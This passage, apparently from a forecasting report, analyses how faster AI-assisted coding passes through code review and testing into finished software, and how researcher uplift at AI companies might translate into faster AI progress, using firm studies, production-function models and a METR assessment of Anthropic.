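This evidence does not show how often productivity recovers after an early slowdown. Even if most of the four cases ended well, that would not justify giving AI tools a 75% chance of doing the same, because two of the cases did not start with a measured fall, the recovery in manufacturing is incomplete, and the recovery in hospitals depended on the location.

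To judge what an early slowdown means, a forecaster has to compare how common such slowdowns are among technologies that later succeed and among those that later fail. Knowing how often technologies recover from one would not be enough. If slowdowns are about equally common in both groups, they are no evidence either way. If they are more common among failures, which seems likely, a slowdown should lower the forecast somewhat. The cases show only that successful technologies sometimes start badly or take a long time to help. This refutes the claim that a tool that slows people down today will never speed them up, but it gives no reason to treat the slowdown as a good sign.

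The delays don't provide a usable average either. They range from about three years in the better-placed hospitals to about 40 for electric power. The longest delays occurred where owners had to build new buildings, which most programmers do not need in order to use AI. In METR's trials, the returning programmers went from a measured slowdown to a probable speedup in about a year, faster than in any of these cases.

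More fundamentally, a case in which people slowly adapted to a stable technology is a poor guide to how quickly a fast-improving one becomes good enough to use. French mill owners used much the same kinds of machine in 1840 as in 1806, with many small improvements, and the biggest change was in how they organized their mills. The slowdown in the 2025 trial, by contrast, probably came mainly from an unreliable tool.

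Differences within each case are more useful for forecasting. Adoption went better in young firms than in old ones, in places with plenty of technical expertise, and in organizations that could copy a working design. The companies that build AI are mostly young and full of technical experts, and they can change their procedures quickly. If these patterns carry over, they should have smaller early losses than the average user and recover sooner. This supports only a modest adjustment in their favor, because the evidence comes from factories and hospitals with very different technologies.

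## Following faster coding through to finished software

A programmer who gets through an early slowdown and learns to code much faster with AI may not finish much more software. Colleagues still have to review the code, automated systems have to test it, and someone has to decide when to release it.

### A process with two stages

Suppose a team has 100 working hours a week. Each change to its program takes six hours to write and four hours to review, so the team finishes ten changes a week. AI then cuts the writing time to three hours but doesn't change the review time.

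If everyone keeps their old job, the writers now produce 20 changes a week, but the reviewers can still review only ten in their 40 hours. Output stays the same, and ten unreviewed changes pile up each week. If writers can switch to reviewing, each change takes seven hours in total and the team finishes 14.3 a week, a gain of 43%. Writing speed rose by 100%, so pass-through is 43%. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could finish at most 25 changes a week, or 2.5 times its old output.

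AI can also make review slower. If AI-written changes take five hours to review, the team with fixed jobs finishes eight a week, 20% fewer than before it had AI. The flexible team still gains 25%.

An average can hide this kind of problem. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes work in which AI shortens the average job but makes some jobs much longer, partly because reviewers miss plausible-looking errors that later require rework. Suppose changes reach a single reviewer at random, one every 80 minutes on average, and each takes an hour to review. A change then waits an average of 90 minutes before its review begins, by the standard formula for such queues. Now suppose nine in ten changes take 30 minutes to review and the rest take four hours. The average review falls to 51 minutes, but the average wait rises to 113 minutes because every slow review holds up the changes behind it.

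### Coding agents at 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) looks for bottlenecks in data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

The firms adopted AI tools at different times. Chen and Stratton compared the change in each firm's work after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that adopted later or not at all. This staggered difference-in-differences design removes trends that all the firms share. It assumes that without AI, adopters' work would have changed as it did at the other firms. Chen and Stratton find this plausible because the time firms spend on legal approval, security checks and pilot projects varies widely, for reasons that probably have little to do with their growth. The assumption would fail if firms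 tended to adopt agents while making other big changes.

With AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions in a chat, lines of code rose by 12%, commits (saved sets of changes) by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues in Jira, a program that teams use to track tasks. A team resolves an issue once the code for it is in use. Neither issues nor epics, which are whole projects or features, increased significantly after firms adopted agents. The estimates are compatible with a gain in output of at most 12%. Firms wrote 30% more code, so probably no more than about 40% of that increase passed through to finished work. Based on the 23% rise in pull requests instead, the limit is about 52%.

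Counting issues would miss a gain if each issue had become bigger, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. They found no change in the average. They also found no clear evidence that firms used the extra speed to cut staff. Their estimates rule out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9%, but the estimate for engineers is less precise and is consistent with a fall of up to 13.8%. Output per engineer could therefore have grown more than output per firm.

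Code review seems to hold up much of the missing gain. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), quoting Ars Technica's coverage of the paper, reports that the time between submitting a pull request and merging it into the main program rose 49%. Reviewers also left 35% more comments on each pull request. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25%.

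These averages imply that a firm that used to submit 100 pull requests had 13 sent back and 87 accepted without changes or left alone. With agents, it submits 123 and has about 31 sent back. The number not sent back rises by about 6%, from 87 to about 92, while the total rises by 23%.

A longer review does not by itself reduce output. If every change takes three days to review instead of two, each arrives a day later, but just as many arrive each month. The longer review time is better evidence of a queue or extra rework than of lower output. Output falls when people spend the time they saved on repairs, or when code never passes review.

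### Too much code or worse code

Chen and Stratton's model allows AI to affect both how fast programmers write code and how good the code is. Faster writing gives reviewers more pull requests, and lower quality means each one needs more work before they can accept it. Either can create a bottleneck, but the remedies differ. A firm with too many pull requests can move people from writing to reviewing. If the code is worse, the added reviewers will spend much of their time asking for fixes, and Pipeline Mag quotes the paper as concluding that relieving the bottleneck would require better technology.

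Each pull request drew 35% more comments without getting significantly bigger, which suggests lower quality. There were also 23% more pull requests, so the total number of comments rose by about 66%, while the share of workers who review code rose by only 14%.

Stricter rules could also explain part of the increase. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that after AI-written code caused outages, the company required a senior engineer to approve such code. Only one person could approve changes on this engineer's project, and that person looked at them about once a week. A rule like this can create a long queue even if most of the code is good.

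AI can also review code, but people still did most of the work at these firms. Slashdot reports that about 80% of the firms used AI review tools by March 2026, but that AI accounted for only 23.3% of review comments and 10.8% of pull requests.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang traced the gain through more stages, using data on over 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each new AI user with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of the study many people who appeared not to use AI were using it privately.

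The study compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that complete tasks on their own. People who had adopted all three wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and changed 3.9 times as many files. They made 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and made 1.3 times as many releases.

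The gain shrinks most between lines of code and files, before any review, and wordier code may account for part of that drop. The share of the gain that reaches releases therefore depends heavily on the starting measure. A 30% gain in releases is about 2% of the gain in lines but 20% of the gain in pull requests. Pull requests are the better starting point for a forecast because they are closer to useful pieces of work.

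Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, adds that the study did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, because they cannot release software. The 30% therefore reflects only the first two generations of tools, while the gain in pull requests includes all three. Counting releases also misses any increase in what each release contains. Both problems make pass-through look lower than it was.

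Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which software passes through several layers. At each layer, the material from the layer before combines with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one of these can replace the other. At zero, they are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra code achieves nothing without extra human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate a value of 0.25, which is close to that extreme. A standard formula for one layer with this elasticity is

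Y = [a × X^(−3) + (1 − a) × H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

Y is the layer's output, X is the material it receives, H is human effort, and a is the weight on X. The exponent is (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If a is one half and X and H both start at 1, doubling both inputs doubles output, but doubling X alone raises it by 21%. Multiplying X alone by ten raises output by 26%, which is about the most that extra code could achieve without more human effort.

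Demirer and colleagues chose the elasticity that best fits the drop from code to releases, so its low value is not separate evidence of a bottleneck. The elasticity also describes a process in which people still do the checking. If AI took over review, H would no longer limit AI's work in the same way.

Testing can also delay software. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites data from CircleCI, whose service builds and tests code automatically. The amount of code going through its system rose by 59%, but the median team merged 7% less into its main branch, the central version of its program. These changes could both happen if a minority of teams produced most of the growth. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years.

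Demirer and colleagues also found that new apps have become more common since mid-2025, sharply so in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. This loss between release and use matters less for AI research, because an AI company can use a better training method without finding customers for it.

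### A company that ordered its engineers to double output

A company can get more code through review by changing how it reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company with several hundred engineers and no limits on their use of AI tools. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

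Little changed right after the announcement, but the company came close to its doubling target in the tenth month. The number of pull requests rose by about 12% when a programmer started using AI, then kept growing with further use. After removing changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that it reached about 1.5 times the old level. The rest of the doubling could have come from other changes at the company, or from improvements in AI that helped everybody at once.

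He and colleagues found that the added pull requests were larger and included proportionally more features and bug fixes. That is the opposite of what you would expect if engineers under pressure to raise their pull request count were splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

However, early adopters were nearly two standard deviations more productive than other programmers even before they used AI. He and colleagues avoided mistaking this difference for an effect of AI by comparing each person's output before and after adoption.

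*Agentic Code Review*, by Osmani, cites data from the analytics company GitClear showing that daily AI users produced about four times as much code as people who did not use AI, but were only about 12% more productive than they had been a year earlier. Osmani sees this gap as a review problem, but much of it could exist because prolific programmers use AI more, since the first figure compares different people while the second compares the same people over time.

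At the company with the target, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the order, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and people increasingly approved code without commenting. The company therefore let more code through review, while reviewers at the Jellyfish firms took longer and asked for more changes.

The number of changes that engineers later had to undo or fix stayed flat. This is encouraging, but damage that took longer to appear could have gone unnoticed, as it could have in the 2025 trial. The company may also have doubled its merged pull requests without doubling the finished software its customers received.

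Reviewers may be getting less strict for reasons other than agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 programmers in projects that adopted agents with 228 in projects that showed no agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. Programmers in the comparison group may still have used AI in ways that left no trace, so the result does not rule out AI as a cause.

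### A temporary dip or a lasting limit

Finished output did not clearly fall in any of these studies, so they don't show an adoption dip like the one in American factories. Only a small share of the gain from faster coding reached finished software, and a forecaster still needs to know whether that share will grow.

Chen and Stratton updated their paper in November 2026. Woodruff (2026) gives the new figures in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The figures cover 655 firms and extend to August 2026.

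| Change after adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 30% more | 44% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more | 36% more |
| Time from submission to merging or approval | 49% longer | 56% longer |
| Comments per pull request | 35% more | 39% more |
| Resolved issues | No significant change, and at most 12% more | 14% more, of borderline significance |

The new central estimate for resolved issues is above the plausible range in the August version. It implies a pass-through of about 31% from lines of code, or 38% from pull requests. The set of firms changed between versions, so the comparison does not track the same firms over time, but it does suggest that the August result was too early to establish that agents add nothing to output.

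Review slowed as output grew, so firms do not seem to have produced more by removing the review bottleneck. Code waited about 60% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took almost 59% longer. Firms had started to adapt, though. Chen and Stratton estimate that work on coding fell by 22.7% and work on review rose by 43.4%. This adaptation is limited because people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews, and a newly hired reviewer would first have to learn how the program works.

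Comparing generations of tools also gives some evidence about change over time. In Demirer and colleagues' study, autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%. Agents that work alongside people then took the total gain in commits from 40% to 140%, which implies that these agents alone raised commits by about 71% (2.4/1.4), and they raised releases by 20%. For both generations, the percentage gain in releases was thus about 28% of the gain in commits. The estimates are too rough for the match to mean much, but there is no sign that this share was larger with the better tool, and releases increased more because people wrote more code.

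Data from the company with the doubling target give more support to a slow recovery. Its programmers gained more as they used AI more, and He and colleagues found no clear jump after any of three major model releases. This fits learning and gradual reorganization better than a sudden improvement in the tools. But the records do not include which model each programmer used, and the most enthusiastic users may also have gained the most from each new model. The gains were also much larger in code repositories created since 2022. Older repositories had almost no gains, so practice alone seems to have helped little there.

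Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing jobs and workplaces. The sample is not neutral because it consists of customers talking to their supplier, and companies may reorganize most where they already expect AI to help. Some companies are planning far larger changes. According to Reuters, as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Meta's leaders drew up a plan in January 2026 for AI to do much of its employees' daily work, with smaller teams in charge. The plan is evidence of what managers expect, but it doesn't show that output has increased.

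Reorganization can probably raise pass-through, but as in the two-stage example, only up to a limit unless review also gets faster. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's simulations, software output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341%. Over five years, that is growth of roughly 10% a year in the first case and 35% in the second. Both results follow from the model's assumptions, so they are not evidence of which will happen.

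Demirer's team expects better AI to ease the bottlenecks, according to Eastwood. That seems likely, since one company has already moved much of its review to AI without an immediate rise in faulty code. The bottlenecks should last as long as people have to check most changes. That could be a short time at some companies and much longer at those where mistakes are expensive.

### How AI companies differ

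Employees of AI companies use AI tools much more than most other people do. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that almost everyone at OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex. In June 2026, the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that in a given week, 95% of active users within OpenAI used plugins, which connect agents to a company's data and tools. The figure was 21% at its most advanced customers and 9% at typical ones. But tokens and plugins only measure how much people use AI, and a researcher can generate 50 times as much text without finishing many more experiments.

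The kind of code matters more for how much of a coding speedup reaches the finished work. Nobody has to check whether colleagues can maintain a program written for a single experiment. Much of this code is also new, like the repositories where He and colleagues found the largest gains. Because the researcher needs a result rather than a software release, some of the later stages in Demirer and colleagues' data don't apply. An AI company can also build review tools around its own newest models before anyone else has access to them.

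Other differences could lower pass-through. Unlike a bug in an ordinary app, which often visibly breaks something, a bug in an experiment can produce a believable wrong answer. A team that doesn't notice may spend weeks building on that answer, so checking less can lose more time than it saves. Few people may know the large shared programs for training and serving models well enough to approve changes, as at the Jellyfish firms. Once the code for an experiment is ready, the researcher may also have to wait for computing power to run it.

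O'Reilly reports that Anthropic's engineers merged 67% more pull requests per person per day as the company grew and used Claude more. Like the company with the doubling target, Anthropic evidently got much more code through the middle of the process, but the figure does not measure how many more useful experiments its researchers completed. For work on large shared programs, a pass-through of 20 to 40% from pull requests is a reasonable starting point because it matches the two large studies. Pass-through is probably higher for short experiments, since less of the work has to wait for another person's approval.

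## Converting researcher speed into the pace of AI progress

For an AI company, a finished experiment is only a step toward a better model. Production functions, which relate output to the quantities of inputs, can describe how faster coding contributes to researcher uplift and, in turn, to the pace of AI progress.

### From coding speed to better models

Suppose coding fills a share β of a researcher's time, and AI makes coding g times as fast without speeding up anything else. If the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work, researcher uplift U is

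U = 1 / (β/g + 1 − β)

The sum in brackets is the time the old workload now takes, as a fraction of the time it used to take.

Faster researchers speed up software progress, meaning better algorithms and training methods that get more capability out of the same computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests the formula

S = U^0.55 × E^0.45

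S is the pace of software progress relative to the pace without AI. E is experiment compute, the computing power used to test research ideas, relative to what the company would have had without AI, so E is 1 if AI doesn't change the amount. The exponents are the weights of labor and computing power. Economists call this kind of equation a Cobb-Douglas function. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace of progress, while doubling labor alone raises it by 46%.

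AI research acceleration, A, also depends on the computing power that goes into training the final models:

A = (2/3) × S + 1/3

This is because Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to software and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't accelerate.

All these weights are educated guesses. Redwood Research also considers labor weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Spending is another source of evidence, because a company that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to its weight. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model, which suggests a labor weight near the lower end of the range. But companies base their spending on what they believe staff and computing power are worth, and they may be wrong.

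### What the 2025 slowdown would do to AI progress

In the 2025 trial, coding tasks took 19% longer with AI. A researcher who codes half the time would need 0.5 × 1.19 + 0.5 = 1.095 times as long for the same work, so they would work at 1/1.095, or about 0.91, of their old speed. Software progress would run at 0.91^0.55, or about 0.95, of its old pace, and overall AI progress at 0.97.

| Effect of AI on coding | Coding uplift | Researcher uplift | Software progress | Overall AI progress |
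|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Follow-up, returning programmers | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Coding twice as fast | 2 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Coding takes no time | Unlimited | 2 | 1.46 | 1.31 |

The change between METR's two trials would therefore move overall AI progress from about 3% slower to about 4% faster. Differences this small would be hard to detect in the pace of model improvement.

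Researchers can also stop using a tool that slows them down, so even the 3% loss should be temporary if they notice it. The programmers in the trial did not notice that they were slower. Still, a bad coding tool can reduce an AI company's progress by a few percent until somebody notices, while a good one could increase it by much more.

The low limit in the last row of the table assumes that researchers keep the same mix of work. If code took almost no time to write, they would use much more of it, for example by running several versions of an experiment instead of taking a day to decide which one to run.

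### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa's July 2026 analysis of Anthropic allows researchers to change their mix of work. It starts from the amount of code they produce, not from how fast they write it. If q_c is the quantity of code and q_o is the quantity of other work, the value of research Y is

Y = q_c^β × q_o^(1−β)

If the amount of code rises by a factor of M and other work stays the same, researcher uplift is M^β, where β is the share of a researcher's time spent coding. Anthropic's merged code rose eightfold, so if coding takes half of a researcher's time, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

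This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1 between code and other work. Nobody knows the true value, so Kwa also used a more general function:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1))

In this model, M = g^σ / U^(σ−1) if researchers divide their time in the way that gets the most research done. The table shows what an eightfold rise in code would then imply.

| Elasticity σ | Coding uplift g | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift U |
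|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Researcher uplift hardly changes even though the other columns change enormously, because the differences in coding speedup and in time spent coding almost cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers soon have enough of it and spend less time coding. AI must then have made coding extremely fast for output to rise eightfold, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a modest speedup is enough to explain the extra output.

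If a forecaster knew only that coding was 8 times as fast, the estimate of researcher uplift would depend more heavily on the elasticity, rising from 2.2 with an elasticity of 0.5 to 4.5 with an elasticity of 2. Kwa therefore recommends measuring code output rather than coding speed.

The stability is partly luck. For elasticities near 1, the estimate changes in proportion to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. If code output rose 30-fold, the same range of elasticities would give uplifts from 3.5 to 8.5. The shortcut will become less reliable as AI companies produce more code.

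The eightfold rise also limits how low the elasticity can be. If it were zero, even instant coding would at most double the amount of both code and other work. Kwa thinks it reasonable that coding is less than 23 times as fast and still takes more than 17% of researchers' time, which implies an elasticity of at least 0.5. Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 for ordinary software, which would require coding at Anthropic to be about 270 times as fast. Either research is more flexible than the process they studied, or much of Anthropic's extra code has little value.

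With a labor weight of 0.55, an uplift of 2.83 makes software progress 1.77 times as fast. Kwa compares this figure with Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of overall progress. But overall progress also depends on larger training runs, which Kwa's calculation leaves out. Including them lowers the acceleration to about 1.5 times.

### How much of the code is useful

The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, so it probably overstates researcher uplift. AI may speed up routine code more than critical code, such as the code for a large experiment. When Kwa allowed for this, the estimated uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

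AI also tends to write wordier code. Ten programmers in the 2025 trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and Kwa estimates that they wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If the same were true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise would shrink to 4.4-fold, and researcher uplift would fall to between 1.84 and 2.08.

Kwa doubts that the wordiness of AI code inflates total code output by more than a factor of about two. Code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, so a switch from human code to wordier AI code can't explain much of it.

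Another problem is that people use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include drawing a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. AI may speed up such work more than 20-fold, but the result may be only 5 to 20% as valuable as normal code. *My picture of the present in AI* describes the same shift toward low-value work that suits AI. People may also write extra code because it has become more fun.

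Nate Rush, who worked on the 2025 trial, gives these problems more weight than Kwa does. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's useful code has grown by a factor closer to 2.5 than 8. Researcher uplift would then be about 1.6, software progress 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.2 times as fast. Rush also objects to drawing such a large conclusion from a single measure, which seems more important. The answer depends mostly on how much the code is worth, and the formulas can't determine that.

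Other errors could make the simple estimate too low. If AI also made work other than coding just 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Weighing all this, Kwa considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, which implies that overall progress was about 1.4 times as fast.

In April 2026, Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that AI had sped up Anthropic's researchers by a factor of 1.55, which translates to about 1.2 for overall progress. Anthropic's staff had reported a typical productivity gain of 4 times, but Redwood Research believed that well-informed employees who had thought carefully about the question would put the gain closer to 1.5 times. Outsiders using nearly the same formulas at about the same time thus disagreed about whether AI was helping a little or a lot.

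### From doubled progress back to the researchers

The same formulas can also be used to estimate researcher speed from the pace of AI progress. Cotra used them this way in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

If the pace of overall progress doubles while training compute grows at its usual rate, software must supply the whole increase. If software accounts for two-thirds of normal progress, it must advance (2 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 2.5 times as fast. If it accounts for only half, it must advance 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it came from AI. Cotra also assumes that labor and experiment compute are about equally important. The speedup in software progress is then the square root of the researcher uplift, so the uplift must be between 4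 and 9.

The researcher uplift needed to make software progress 2.5 times as fast depends heavily on the labor weight. The table shows this uplift, which is 2.5^(1/w) for a labor weight of w.

| Labor weight | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 21 |

Other forecasts vary as widely. Redwood Research reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, overall progress doubles at an uplift of about 8. Anthropic estimated in April 2026 that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing. If that meant ten times the uplift of 4 that its staff reported, or 40, the labor weight would have to be about 0.25. Redwood Research was very skeptical of this estimate, because by its formula an uplift of 40 would make overall progress more than five times as fast.

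The measured acceleration is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3. If AI caused all of the acceleration, a labor weight of 0.55 implies a researcher uplift of 2 to 12.

The required uplift also rises over time as the easier discoveries run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that research effort and the efficiency of AI software have each tripled every year, which suggests that each tripling of efficiency takes a tripling of effort. For software to keep improving 2.5 times as fast, effort would have to grow by a factor of 3^2.5, or about 16, each year, which is 5.2 times the usual factor of 3. If better AI had to supply that extra growth through labor alone, researcher uplift would have to grow 20-fold a year, doubling about every three months.

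By this arithmetic, an uplift of 5.3 would have to reach about 11 after three months just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's adjustment for harder discoveries gives a similar figure, perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12, but their earlier answer of 4 was well above outside estimates, so their agreement with these figures is weak support.

A full year at the doubled pace would require an uplift of more than 100, far above what the staff report. So either discoveries probably get harder more slowly than this calculation assumes, or something besides AI probably contributed to the acceleration for at least part of the year. Cotra allows that progress may have sped up at first for a mix of reasons.

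*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies similar reasoning to the question of when progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power. For that to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the 2025 trial. If AI had no effect on productivity at the start of that 16-point rise and multiplied it by 4 at the end, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain was 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9% per point.

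Starting from the trial's researcher uplift of 0.91 instead of 1 raises the figure only to about 10%. Counting only labor's contribution to research, weighted at 0.55, lowers it to about 5%. So the early slowdown matters much less to this calculation than how one treats computing power. The paper projects that the gain per point will keep rising, and it appeared before METR's assessment, so it doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

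### Can better researchers make up for scarce experiments?

Every result so far depends on the assumption that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiment compute. They could choose experiments more carefully, test ideas on smaller models, or find mistakes before a long run begins. But most ideas eventually need testing, and a large test takes compute however well it is designed.

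Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labor and computing power replace each other. They used the function

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is research compute, L is labor, and γ is the weight on compute. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, not between code and other work. If σ is high, companies should buy much more compute when its price falls relative to wages.

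One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labor can replace computing power quite easily.

However, companies may have bought more computing power because their experiments had to get bigger. Results from a small model may not hold for one a thousand times larger. Whitfill and Wu ran a second version that counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its newest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, because models grew faster than computing power got cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from the theoretical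 minimum of zero. In this version, extra labor adds almost nothing without more of these experiments.

The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time would. The second version is especially sensitive to such a change, because it in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company can run has never changed.

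AI researchers tend to see computing power as the bottleneck. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports that most of the researchers it interviewed said that if labor became abundant, the main constraint would be the time needed to run experiments. One said there was already a backlog of experiments.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* uses a thought experiment to argue the other side. It describes an AI company with a normal amount of computing power but fewer and less skilled employees, who have only a fiftieth of the usual working time. A normal company, by the essay's guess, would match this company's progress in a tenth of the time or less. If labor makes that much difference, another 50-fold increase beyond the normal company should also help a great deal.

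The argument is persuasive only if companies don't already have about as much labor as their computing power can support. Research needs both, so cutting labor slows it, but adding labor helps only until computing power runs short. Companies choose their staff and computing power to suit each other, so they may already be near that point. Still, it would be surprising if human researchers happened to work at exactly the fastest speed their computers could support.

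How much the dispute matters in practice depends on the size of the uplift. The table applies the same kind of function to three values of researcher uplift, with a labor weight of 0.55 and no change in experiment compute. The last column gives the uplift needed to double overall AI progress.

| Elasticity between labor and experiment compute | Software progress at an uplift of 0.91 | At 2.83 | At 10 | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
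|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.6 | 2.0 | Impossible |
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Impossible |

For a small slowdown like the one in 2025, the elasticity hardly affects the estimated pace of research. At an uplift of 10, software progress could speed up fivefold or not at all, depending on the elasticity. A forecaster in 2025 could therefore have converted the trial's result into a pace of research fairly safely, but could not have used the same formula with confidence for a large future gain.

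The same uncertainty affects forecasts of full automation. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that once AI can do all the research, software would improve 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Whitfill and Wu show that whether progress then keeps accelerating also depends on the elasticity. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power eventually limits progress, unless each discovery makes later ones easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible. Above 1, progress could keep accelerating if the gains from research are large enough.

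METR's assessment now provides some evidence about the elasticity. With these weights, no amount of labor could double overall progress if it were below about 0.53. If AI caused most of the doubling at Anthropic, labor and experiment compute are probably not strong complements, at least for the uplifts reached so far. An elasticity somewhat below 1 would fit both the doubling and the researchers' complaints about waiting for experiments.

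AI can also change how much compute is available for experiments, because agents run on the same kinds of chips. The table holds this amount constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents took a fifth of the compute that would have gone to experiments, Kwa's figure of 1.77 for software progress would fall to about 1.6. But better-written code can reduce the compute each experiment needs.

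*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the tasks within research as complements but leaves a full account of computing power to later work. More data from the companies could narrow the dispute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which considers Whitfill and Wu's results inconclusive, proposes that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute. This would be expensive, though less so with AI labor instead of people. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expected little from either alone but a lot from both together, that would suggest researchers can't easily make up for scarce experiments.

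## Checking against acceleration measured inside an AI company

Production functions estimate the pace of AI progress from how fast researchers work. METR's assessment of Anthropic instead measured how fast the models had improved, then tried to work out how much of the change came from AI.

### What METR could see

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October 2026, with about 2.5 full-time-equivalent staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

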